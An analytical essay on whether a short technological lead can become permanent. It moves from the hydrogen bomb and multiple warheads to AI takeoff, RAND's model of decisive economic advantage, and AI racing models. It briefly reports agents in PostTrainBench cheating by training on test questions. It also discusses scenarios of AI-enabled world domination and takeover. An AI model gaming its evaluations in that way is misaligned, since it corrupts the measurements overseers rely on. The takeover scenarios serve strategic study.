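Castle Bravo's designers misjudged the lithium in its fuel. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in its reprint of Bethe (1950), puts their predicted yield at six megatons, slightly above the figure Ord gives. Most of the lithium was lithium-7. Fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily.

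The explosion threw up far more radioactive coral than anyone had prepared for, and the wind carried it east over inhabited islands. More than 200 Marshall Islanders were in its path, and American authorities took two days or more to evacuate them. Many suffered radiation sickness or burns, and some later developed thyroid tumours. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September.

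The accident turned much of world opinion against nuclear testing, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt within weeks. It also exposed part of the design. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, worked out from Japanese measurements of the fallout that much of the energy had come from splitting ordinary uranium around the fusion fuel.

The United States had more time to check its calculations than it knew. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb until almost 21 months after Bravo, and physicists could have studied how lithium-7 reacts with fast neutrons without exploding a bomb. But American officials had seen the Soviet test of August 1953 and could not know how far behind the Soviet designers were.

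### York's counterfactual

The physicist Herbert York had worked on the hydrogen bomb and was the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the United States set up to compete with Los Alamos in designing the bomb. After the government had declassified most of the committee's report, he tried to work out what following the committee's advice would have risked. He set out the argument in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) and developed it in a book, *The Advisors* (York, 1976).

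York compares the actual history with two alternatives, a "most probable" world and a "worst plausible" one. In both, the United States renounces the hydrogen bomb but improves its fission bombs, as the committee had advised. The Soviet Union ignores this restraint and tests its layered bomb in August 1953, as it did in reality. The test alarms American leaders, who start a crash programme.

The real programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the Mike test. At the same pace, a programme begun in August 1953 would have produced a two-stage bomb in the spring of 1956. York thinks it might have been ready by September 1955, because scientists would have had better computers and results from earlier boosting tests.

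The two alternatives differ in when the Soviet Union tests its own two-stage bomb.

| | First American two-stage test | First Soviet two-stage test |
|---|---|---|
| Actual history | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would have been ahead by at most about five months. York argues that this would have made no real difference, because it takes years to go from a successful test to a large number of weapons. The United States could also produce weapons faster. In the mid-1950s it had more than ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and it could have used King in the few cases that called for a very large bomb.

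York thinks a later Soviet test is more likely because Mike strongly stimulated Soviet scientists by showing that a much better design existed, just as Hiroshima had shown that a fission bomb was possible. Mike's fallout may also have contained clues, although Soviet scientists later claimed to have bungled the analysis. The dates fit York's argument. According to Gorelik, the Soviet Union did not give up on the tube until the end of 1953, and Sakharov found the two-stage design the following year.

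York also considers a more hopeful outcome, in which both countries put off the hydrogen bomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and could agree to limit it. He thinks the chance of this was much less than even, but that the benefit would have been great enough to justify a small risk.

York's American dates may be too early. Teller and Ulam found the two-stage design during the final calculations for George, a fusion experiment that the United States added to its 1951 tests because of the Soviet atomic bomb. Without a hydrogen bomb programme there might have been no George, and the discovery might have taken longer than York allows.

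His worst case may also be too mild. He wrote two decades before Russia published its records and did not know that Soviet files had contained the idea of radiation compression since 1948. In January 1949 Sakharov suggested using an extra plutonium charge to squeeze his layers. If he had also seen Fuchs's papers, he might have reached the two-stage design years earlier. Gorelik considers it good luck for humanity that Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, refused to show intelligence data to the head of Sakharov's group.

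Goncharov's account suggests that permission, even if granted, might not have led Sakharov to the papers on radiation compression. The request was only for measurements of how readily deuterium and tritium fuse, and the scientists received those a few weeks later without learning where they came from.

### Sakharov's view of Stalin

Sakharov came to think that Teller had been right to press for the hydrogen bomb. In a passage from 1989 that Gorelik quotes, he writes that Stalin and Beria already understood the weapon's potential and would never have given it up. They would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and in either case they would have carried on and tried to exploit it.

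Sakharov knew the Soviet programme from the inside, and he had no obvious wish to flatter Teller, whose position on other weapons he opposed. But in 1949 he was a physicist in his twenties with no part in Stalin's decisions, and he gave this opinion four decades later. Gorelik argues for Teller's side throughout.

Even if Sakharov was right, his view does not refute York's main argument, because both of York's alternatives assume that Stalin would have continued developing the hydrogen bomb. It mainly weakens the hope that American restraint would have led to Soviet restraint while Stalin was alive. Stalin died in March 1953, before either country had large numbers of hydrogen bombs that aircraft could deliver.

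An essay in The New York Review of Books points out that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative to building the hydrogen bomb. It suggests that this may have been a great missed opportunity for arms control.

A ban on testing would have kept either side from secretly completing a reliable hydrogen bomb, if proving a design required a full-scale explosion and other countries could detect it. The two sides would still have had to agree on whether a layered bomb counted as a hydrogen bomb. In 1952 a State Department panel chaired by Oppenheimer urged the government not to carry out the first test, code-named Mike, but it went ahead that autumn.

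### How one missile attacks several targets

By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were putting hydrogen bombs on long-range missiles. Some American submarine missiles carried three warheads, but these fell in a cluster around one target. Newer missiles could send each warhead to a different target. They had a small powered platform, called a bus, on top of the last large stage. After that stage burned out, the bus adjusted its direction and speed before releasing each warhead, which then coasted to its target.

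The United States wanted these missiles partly because the Soviet Union was building missile defences around Moscow, and many warheads arriving at once could overwhelm them. Adding warheads was also a cheap way to attack more targets. The United States had decided to stop at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, its main land-based type, but it could still put more warheads on each one.

The United States began deploying these missiles in June 1970 and the Soviet Union in about 1975, so the American lead in deployment was about five years, the same as in flight tests.

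### The missed ban

The best moment for a ban on multiple warheads was probably before the first tests. Satellites could show how many missile silos a country had but not how many warheads each missile carried, whereas ships, aircraft and radar could observe flight tests. The United States and the Soviet Union had planned to announce arms talks in August 1968, days after the first American test. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until November 1969, by which time the United States had been testing for over a year.

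In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging a mutual halt to the deployment of new strategic weapons. That month the American negotiators offered to ban testing and deployment, but insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, which Soviet leaders were almost certain to refuse. The Soviet negotiators proposed banning production and deployment but allowing testing.

Each offer favoured the country that made it. The American offer would have left the United States with a tested technology and the Soviet Union without one, while the Soviet offer would have let Soviet engineers catch up in testing. Neither side pressed hard for a compromise, and the United States began deployment two months later.

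The agreements of May 1972 did not restrict multiple warheads. One froze the number of missile launchers for five years, but not the number of warheads. The other limited missile defences to two sites in each country, which removed much of the original reason for putting many warheads on each missile.

### How the follower gained more

The Soviet Union had built larger missiles than the United States, and a larger missile can carry more warheads. The American Minuteman III carried three. The largest Soviet missile, which NATO called the SS-18, could lift about seven times as much and carried up to ten. The Soviet Union eventually had 308 of these missiles.

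Multiple warheads also made it more attractive to strike first at missiles in their silos. A rough measure is

silos threatened by one missile = warheads on the missile / warheads aimed at each silo.

If an attacker aims two warheads at each silo to be fairly sure of destroying it, it uses up two single-warhead missiles to destroy one enemy missile. A missile with ten warheads threatens five silos, so the 308 SS-18s could threaten 1,540 silos, while the United States had 1,054.

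The calculation assumes that the warheads are accurate and reliable, and analysts disagreed about how well such an attack would work. But the calculation helps explain why American officials spent much of the late 1970s worrying about their land-based missiles, which were now vulnerable to a technology that the United States had introduced.

The reversal mainly affected land-based missiles, and the United States kept part of the benefit. It put about ten warheads each on many of its submarine missiles, which the Soviet Union could not easily find and destroy, and it had more strategic warheads than the Soviet Union throughout the 1970s.

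In December 1974, Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, told reporters that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. His regret is good evidence that the government gave too little thought to what would happen once the Soviet Union caught up, but it does not establish that Soviet leaders would have accepted a ban.

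### What waiting would have been worth

The case for waiting without an agreement is stronger for the hydrogen bomb than for multiple warheads. The United States already had enough fission bombs to deter an attack, so even a Soviet programme that continued in secret would probably have gained little before the United States responded. By waiting, the United States would have lost most of its three-year lead in two-stage weapons. That lead made its arsenal far more destructive but did not stop the Soviet Union from catching up.

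The main reason for the United States to wait on multiple warheads was that the follower, the Soviet Union, had larger missiles and would eventually gain more from putting multiple warheads on its land-based force. But if the United States alone had waited, Soviet engineers could still have gone ahead. The United States needed Soviet agreement, and compliance was easiest to check before testing had finished. Proposals to slow AI also depend on finding a step in development that rivals can observe.

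If York's dates are about right, his method can put a rough limit on what the United States could have lost by waiting. It is much less useful for estimating what waiting might have gained. That depended on how Soviet leaders would have responded to an offer they never received, and on whether Soviet scientists would have found the two-stage design without the example of the Mike test.

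## Can a temporary lead become permanent?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a competitor as having a decisive strategic advantage when its "technological and other advantages" are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The holder could be an AI system, a company or a state. The definition concerns ability, so a holder that chose not to dominate would still have the advantage. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may take much more than the power to destroy, because the holder might also have to be safe from any present or future attack. The United States did not come close to having a decisive strategic advantage during its four-year nuclear monopoly.

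The argument that a lead in AI could bring such an advantage has four premises:

1. AI progress becomes very fast once AI systems do most of the research.
2. The leader stays ahead while this happens.
3. The gap in capability becomes so large that rivals cannot resist.
4. The leader can and will use its advantage before rivals catch up.

Bostrom supported the second premise by comparing the follower's lag with the time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If this transition takes weeks and the follower is six months behind, the leader finishes before the follower starts. If it takes 20 years, the follower goes through almost all of it alongside the leader. Bostrom thought that if it takes months or a few years, the leader might or might not finish before the follower starts.

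### What six months are worth

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every d months and a follower traces the same path t months behind. After T months the leader has doubled its capability T/d times and the follower (T − t)/d times, so

leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(t/d).

| Doubling time | Ratio with a six-month lead | Lead needed for a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 80 months |
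| 6 months | 2 | 40 months |
| 3 months | 4 | 20 months |
| 2 months | 8 | 13 months |
| 1 month | 64 | 7 months |

A lead that hardly matters when capability doubles yearly could therefore be enormous when capability doubles monthly. But the formula no longer contains T, so if the lead and the doubling time stay the same, the ratio stays the same however long the contest lasts.

The ratio between leader and follower increases if growth accelerates. For example, the leader's first doubling might take 12 months, the next six, the next three and so on, with the follower going through the same stages six months later.

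| Months since the start | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 23.25 | 32 | 3.7 | 8.7 |

On this path the leader would become infinitely capable in month 24, which is impossible, so something must slow it down first. If the leader then stops at some limit, the follower reaches the same limit six months later and the ratio falls back to 1. Even explosive growth would make the leader greatly superior only briefly, unless the leader used that time to stop the follower.

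The formula also doesn't specify what capability means. If one company's software is eight times as efficient as another's, it can run eight times as many copies of an equally good model on the same chips, but nobody knows how much military power that would bring.

### Limits on how fast research can go

Suppose AI systems do all AI research, so that better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Whether progress speeds up then depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If doubling the total amount of research ever done more than doubles the software's efficiency, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If efficiency less than doubles, the problems get harder faster than the number of researchers grows, and each doubling takes longer.

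Hardware is the most obvious bottleneck. AI companies already use most of their compute for experiments, so a million AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for chips. More chips would take years to arrive. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) estimates that a chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years to build, and a data centre roughly one to five and a half.

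The best reply is that software can improve a great deal without new chips. Sytsma relies on estimates by Eth and Davidson (2025), who found that recent software progress was equivalent to doubling compute about every six months. They think automating AI research could make this progress three to six times as fast, which would mean a doubling every one or two months. A six-month lead in software would then be equivalent to having 8 to 64 times as much compute, instead of twice as much. This speed-up is a forecast, and it would last only until the automated researchers ran short of good ideas or of compute to test them.

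Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. This objection is stronger against a rapid change in military power than against rapid progress in software.

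### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted the common expectation that AI progress will be gradual and spread over many competitors, but disputed the common conclusion that nobody will therefore get far enough ahead to dominate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

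As evidence, he pointed out that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought Germany in 1939 could probably have defeated the whole world of 1910. A 30-year lead would therefore have been enough for domination during the industrial era, although no country ever had one. If progress became 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years should be enough, and leads of that length are common.

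He argued that an AI project could keep such a lead by hoarding its discoveries. In his model, every project can use all public ideas as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets makes discoveries slightly faster than the others, so its lead grows. It doesn't have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. He also expected research to speed up much more than spying and leaks.

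Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his argument had mistakenly treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that the follower lacks. If the follower gains 30 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the follower gains 300 a year, and the same gap of 90 ideas puts it less than four months behind.

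He compares the two projects to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. If nine-tenths of the leader's progress comes from public research, which acts like a strong wind pushing both cars, the distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

Kokotajlo's mistake was to let the doubling time d shrink in the ratio formula while assuming that the lead t would stay the same. If both shrink twelvefold, the ratio does not change. A six-month lead with yearly doubling and a two-week lead with monthly doubling both give a ratio of about 1.4. Acceleration helps the leader only if its lead shrinks more slowly than the doubling time, which requires the leader to make much of its progress itself and keep the results secret.

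Kokotajlo still believes that the lead needed for domination shrinks as progress accelerates. He also thinks that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably have enough to dominate. This claim is narrower than his 2019 one because it requires research to be concentrated in one place. Copying and distillation make secrecy hard for companies that sell access to their best models, though a company that stopped selling access would reveal less.

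### From better technology to domination

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case that a short lead would be overwhelming. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would be worth decades of ordinary progress.

He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate what a lead of decades can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had had ample time to dig in. A coalition led by the United States, whose military technology he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead, defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

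The Gulf War is imperfect evidence about technology, because the coalition's troops were also far better trained. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that advanced weapons were so effective only because Iraqi units made serious mistakes, such as digging in badly. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, whereas China has several hundred.

Nuclear deterrence is the hardest objection to answer, because a leader that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival by force would have to be almost perfect. Suppose the rival has 200 warheads and the leader has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying them all is

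0.99^200 = 0.13.

To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying every warhead, the leader would need a 99.995 per cent chance of destroying each one. It could not rehearse the whole attack, so it would have to trust its own estimate.

Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence could meet this standard. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that got through. James Fearon, whose argument Rendall and colleagues summarise, replies that nuclear states could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A submarine fleet could use decoys against better sensors, for example. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that might slow things down, but his conclusion depends on the attacker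 improving faster than the defender at every stage.

A leader might also avoid a war. Kokotajlo imagines a company using AI-supported lobbying and activism to gain control of the American government, whose arsenal would not deter this. But the company would still have to deal with other countries.

The leader also has to be willing to act. Kokotajlo suggests that a responsible project might do no more than help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. That would still end the contest, so even a well-meaning leader could make its lead permanent. But it would lose the chance if it hesitated until its lead ran out, or if a rival sabotaged its systems first.

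### Inventing a technology or spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the importance of inventing a technology first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies how past industrial revolutions changed the balance of power. He concludes that the countries that gained most were those that spread general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools, electricity and computers, most widely through their economies.

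In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry and German companies dominated the market for synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, which had many ordinary mechanical engineers to install and adapt them. In the 1980s, Japan overtook the United States in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to become the leading economy. But American companies adopted computers across a wider range of industries, and Japan lost ground.

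Technologies usually spread slowly. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not supply half until about 1920. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings and machines before the motors paid off. If AI spreads in the same way, a six-month lead in developing the best model will matter much less than a ten-year lead in using AI throughout the economy.

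The best reply to Ding is that AI could provide the skills whose shortage delayed earlier technologies. A factory owner in 1900 needed engineers who understood electricity. An AI system that could do an engineer's work might design its own installation, and companies could run many copies of it at once. Some uses also need very little diffusion. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might be able to shut down a rival's forces by hacking, before anyone had deployed them widely.

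Ding's cases are good evidence about AI that people have to learn to use, which describes most AI in use today. They are weaker evidence about AI that could replace those people, because no earlier technology could. Even with such AI, robots, power lines and factories would take time to build. His argument also implies that a country could gain a lasting advantage by deploying AI faster, without ever having the best model.

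### RAND's model of economic dominance

Sytsma's report examines whether a lead in AI could become permanent through economic growth alone. It introduces the term "decisive economic advantage" for an initial lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer feasibly restore the balance in time.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Each gap is a logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means that the blocs are level. Once the initial head start has faded and while hardware is plentiful, two equations determine what happens:

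change in quality gap per year = λx × quality gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap per year = ρ × quality gap + λz × deployment gap

The number λx is the rate at which a quality gap grows or shrinks on its own. If followers catch up by imitating, λx is negative, and at −0.14 the gap would halve in about five years. Likewise, a negative λz means the follower catches up in deployment. The number β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI, and ρ measures how much use increases when AI improves.

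Sytsma finds three mechanisms that can make a lead grow:

- **Intelligence explosion.** If the leader's better AI speeds up its own research enough, λx is positive and the quality gap feeds itself.
- **Development flywheel.** Wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI, which encourages still wider use. This can widen the gap even if λx is negative.
- **Hardware moat.** The leader earns more, buys more chips, deploys more AI and learns from it, which raises its income again. A shortage of chips can then hold back the follower more than the leader.

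With plentiful hardware, the blocs converge if

λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ.

Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps close. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps widen, even though each would shrink on its own. Slow investment can delay this divergence but cannot prevent it.

When hardware is scarce, the hardware moat replaces the flywheel as the mechanism that can sustain a lead. Let μ be the effect of an income gap on the hardware gap, and let λh play the same role for hardware as λx does for quality. If the follower tends to catch up in both quality and hardware, and capital adjusts quickly, the lead grows when β × μ exceeds λx × (λh + μ). For example, with λx and λh at −0.2 and μ at 0.1, the lead grows if β is above 0.2.

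### What the simulations depend on

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each simulation covered 20 years and gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. The blocs converged in 20 to 24 per cent of the runs. The leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income in 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. To reach that ratio from equality in 20 years, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. In the remaining runs the gap was growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average about 30 per cent richer than the follower.

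These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, and five-eighths of that range is positive, which in the model means an intelligence explosion. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have included one by assumption. Of these, 1,942 (78 per cent) reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 (about 5 per cent) of the roughly 1,500 others. Economic feedback alone can produce dominance in the model, but it rarely produces a hundredfold gap within 20 years.

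The leader also reached the hundredfold gap sooner in the runs with an intelligence explosion, after a median of about ten years compared with 14.5 years without one, according to Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The follower was also much less likely to stop the leader. When it began strong measures against the leader's technology and hardware at a fivefold income gap, it avoided the hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without an explosion but in only 12 per cent of those with one.

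The upper limit of 0.5 for λx comes from a short calculation. A six-month doubling time equals logarithmic growth of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast for the leader, an increase of three times the original rate. The report then assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI in the economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives imitation:

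3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53.

The last factor is the least certain. If rivals copied everything immediately, it would be zero, and the leader's faster research would not widen the gap.

Sytsma lists other limits of the model. It assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, although an appendix shows that dominance is still possible when this assumption is relaxed. It also assumes that AI is reliable and stays under control. It includes only two blocs, so the follower cannot find allies. It tracks income rather than military power, but a country with a hundredth of its rival's income might still deter an attack if it had nuclear weapons. Finally, the model assumes that the follower's ability to catch up does not grow as it falls further behind. If it did, the gap could become very large but would eventually stop growing.

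### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI already does a good deal of AI engineering. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of an intelligence explosion may have begun, given how important AI coding agents have become in that work. But coding is only part of research. If it takes up a share p of the total time and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

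times as fast. With coding at 40 per cent of the work and a fivefold speed-up, research as a whole goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise this only to 1.7, unless AI also took over choosing, running and interpreting experiments.

AI can speed up part of the work of producing AI without speeding up the whole by much. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, had made one component of the software for training the company's Gemini models 23 per cent faster. This reduced Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

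PostTrainBench (2026), which Rendall and colleagues cite, tests a larger part of the job. It gave AI agents a small language model that had been through only its initial training, along with one advanced chip and ten hours to improve it. The best agent's models averaged about 23 per cent on the tests, compared with 51 per cent for versions that the original developers had trained further. One agent beat the developers on a narrow test of using software tools. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions. The comparison favours the developers, who had far more time and compute, and newer agents may well do better.

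People's impressions of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, randomly assigned 246 real programming tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Coding agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. But the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to discount researchers' own estimates of their speed-up.

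If AI is greatly speeding up AI research, AI progress should eventually accelerate. The frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen at a fairly steady rate since September 2024. AI's contribution to research may still be growing, because it could be offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Companies have also been adding compute, so even a faster rise would not prove that AI's research contribution was the cause.

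For a lead to grow, AI must also speed up the leader's research more than the follower's. Both can use the coding agents that companies sell to the public, so the leader's advantage comes from models that it uses for months before releasing them. Judging whether λx is positive requires measuring how much faster research goes with those models than with the best ones available to rivals, and nobody has published that comparison.

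## How a lead changes the risks that competitors take

When a leader pulls away, its rivals may give up or take bigger risks to catch up. Economists began studying this choice in the 1980s with models of patent races, in which only the first company to make an invention gets the patent. In those models, a company that hurries risks only its own money. In later models, written with AI and new weapons in mind, a competitor can gain speed by cutting precautions, at the risk of a disaster that harms everyone.

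### When followers give up

Suppose one company could profitably research an invention alone, but two would both expect to lose money if they kept going until one succeeded. One starts a day before the other. A company's chance of making the discovery depends on its experience, and neither can learn faster than the other, so the leader will always have more experience. Eventually the leader will have enough to make continuing worthwhile even against a rival. The follower will not yet have reached that point and will have to quit. Because it can foresee this, it quits on the first day to save money.

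In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues model a race in which any head start, however small, makes the follower drop out, even though it might have got lucky and made the discovery first if it had carried on.

The result changes if the follower can leapfrog the leader, meaning become the favourite. This can happen when research has several stages, because a follower who finishes the first stage early jumps ahead. It can also happen when companies learn about each other's progress only after a delay, because the follower can speed up before the leader notices.

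In one example with a delay, a company can move zero, one or two steps per turn, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. A follower two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then takes the cheaper pace of one step per turn. When two companies are level and near the finish, both take two steps per turn.

When the follower is one step behind, each company has to be unpredictable. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 4, and a sprint of two steps costs 10. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. The follower can tie, and so get an even chance of the patent, only if it sprints while the leader doesn't. In equilibrium, where neither company can do better by changing its plan, the leader sprints 80 per cent of the time and the follower drops out 88 per cent of the time.

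Other patent-race models also link a clear lead to weaker competition. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) and *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) added more uncertainty about research. In both models, the leader works harder than the follower, and each works harder when the gap closes.

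If AI companies behaved like competitors in a patent race, a leader that was far ahead could be careful, because its rivals would have given up. But a follower in a patent race has to pay for its own extra effort. An AI company that was behind might stay in the race longer if it could gain speed by skipping precautions, with other people bearing much of the risk.

### How large a lead has to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

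A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the nearest follower by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can do one of two things:

- let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e) × s to the follower;
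- overtake the leader, which requires a safety level just below s − D and is therefore worth almost s − D.

The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

s − D ≤ (1 − e) × s,

which simplifies to

s ≤ D / e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win, so the follower would overtake. When the leader chooses 0.4, both options are worth about 0.2 to the follower, and it stays behind. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can take full precautions and there is no risk of disaster.

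| Lead (D) | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.25 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The follower never wins in this version of the model, so it never causes a disaster itself. All the danger comes from a leader who cuts precautions to stay ahead.

D is the lead divided by the time a team could save by dropping every precaution. If a team could save 12 months, a six-month lead is a D of 0.5. If it could save 30 months, the same lead is a D of 0.2. With enmity at 0.5, the first leader could be completely safe, while the second would run a 60 per cent risk. Nobody knows whether 12 or 30 months is closer to the truth for AI.

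The top row of the table shows a weakness of the model, which predicts that two equally capable teams are certain to cause a disaster even if they barely mind losing to each other. It predicts this because in the model the smallest advantage decides the race, so each team always gains by being slightly less careful than the other.

### Sharing the prize

Anything that makes losing less painful reduces e and so has the same effect as a longer lead. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the model to study a pledge by AI companies to give away part of any enormous future profits. If the winner gives away a share τ, and companies consider the donated money g times as bad as a disaster (with g between 0 and 1), enmity falls to

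e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × g).

For example, suppose companies pledge half their winnings to causes that they rate at g = 0.4. Enmity of 0.5 then falls to about 0.31. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 36 per cent. The leader's prize is worth only 0.8 after the donation, but its expected gain still rises from 0.4 to 0.51 because it is much more likely to avoid disaster.

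The pledge has to be believable. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such profits might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it. The other companies would then have little reason to rely on the pledge, and enmity would not change.

### More teams and more information

To study the effect of the number of teams, Armstrong and colleagues gave each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability matter more than differences in precaution. The average gap between the best team and the second best is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams. If μ is 1, the average gap is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. With five teams, the leader can therefore take fewer precautions before losing the lead.

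They also compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
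| 2 teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every case compared, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has to choose one level of safety to use whether it is leading or behind, and a small cut in precautions improves its odds of winning only a little. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak. When all teams know their own and each other's capabilities, the leader takes large risks if a rival is close behind.

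Knowing about rivals as well as oneself (full information) is sometimes safer than knowing only about oneself, as in the last row of the table, where capability and enmity are both low.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. The risk then comes from weak winners, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to just over 1 per cent.

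AI companies are closest to the full-information case, because benchmark scores show them roughly how good their rivals' released models are. They know much less about the models rivals keep in-house. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust or reach an agreement, even though their model of the race might seem to favor more secrecy.

### When the best team might still lose

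Real research involves luck, so the more capable team doesn't always finish first. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the model for a race between two states. If one state's score, its capability minus its safety, is higher than the other's by k, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × k)).

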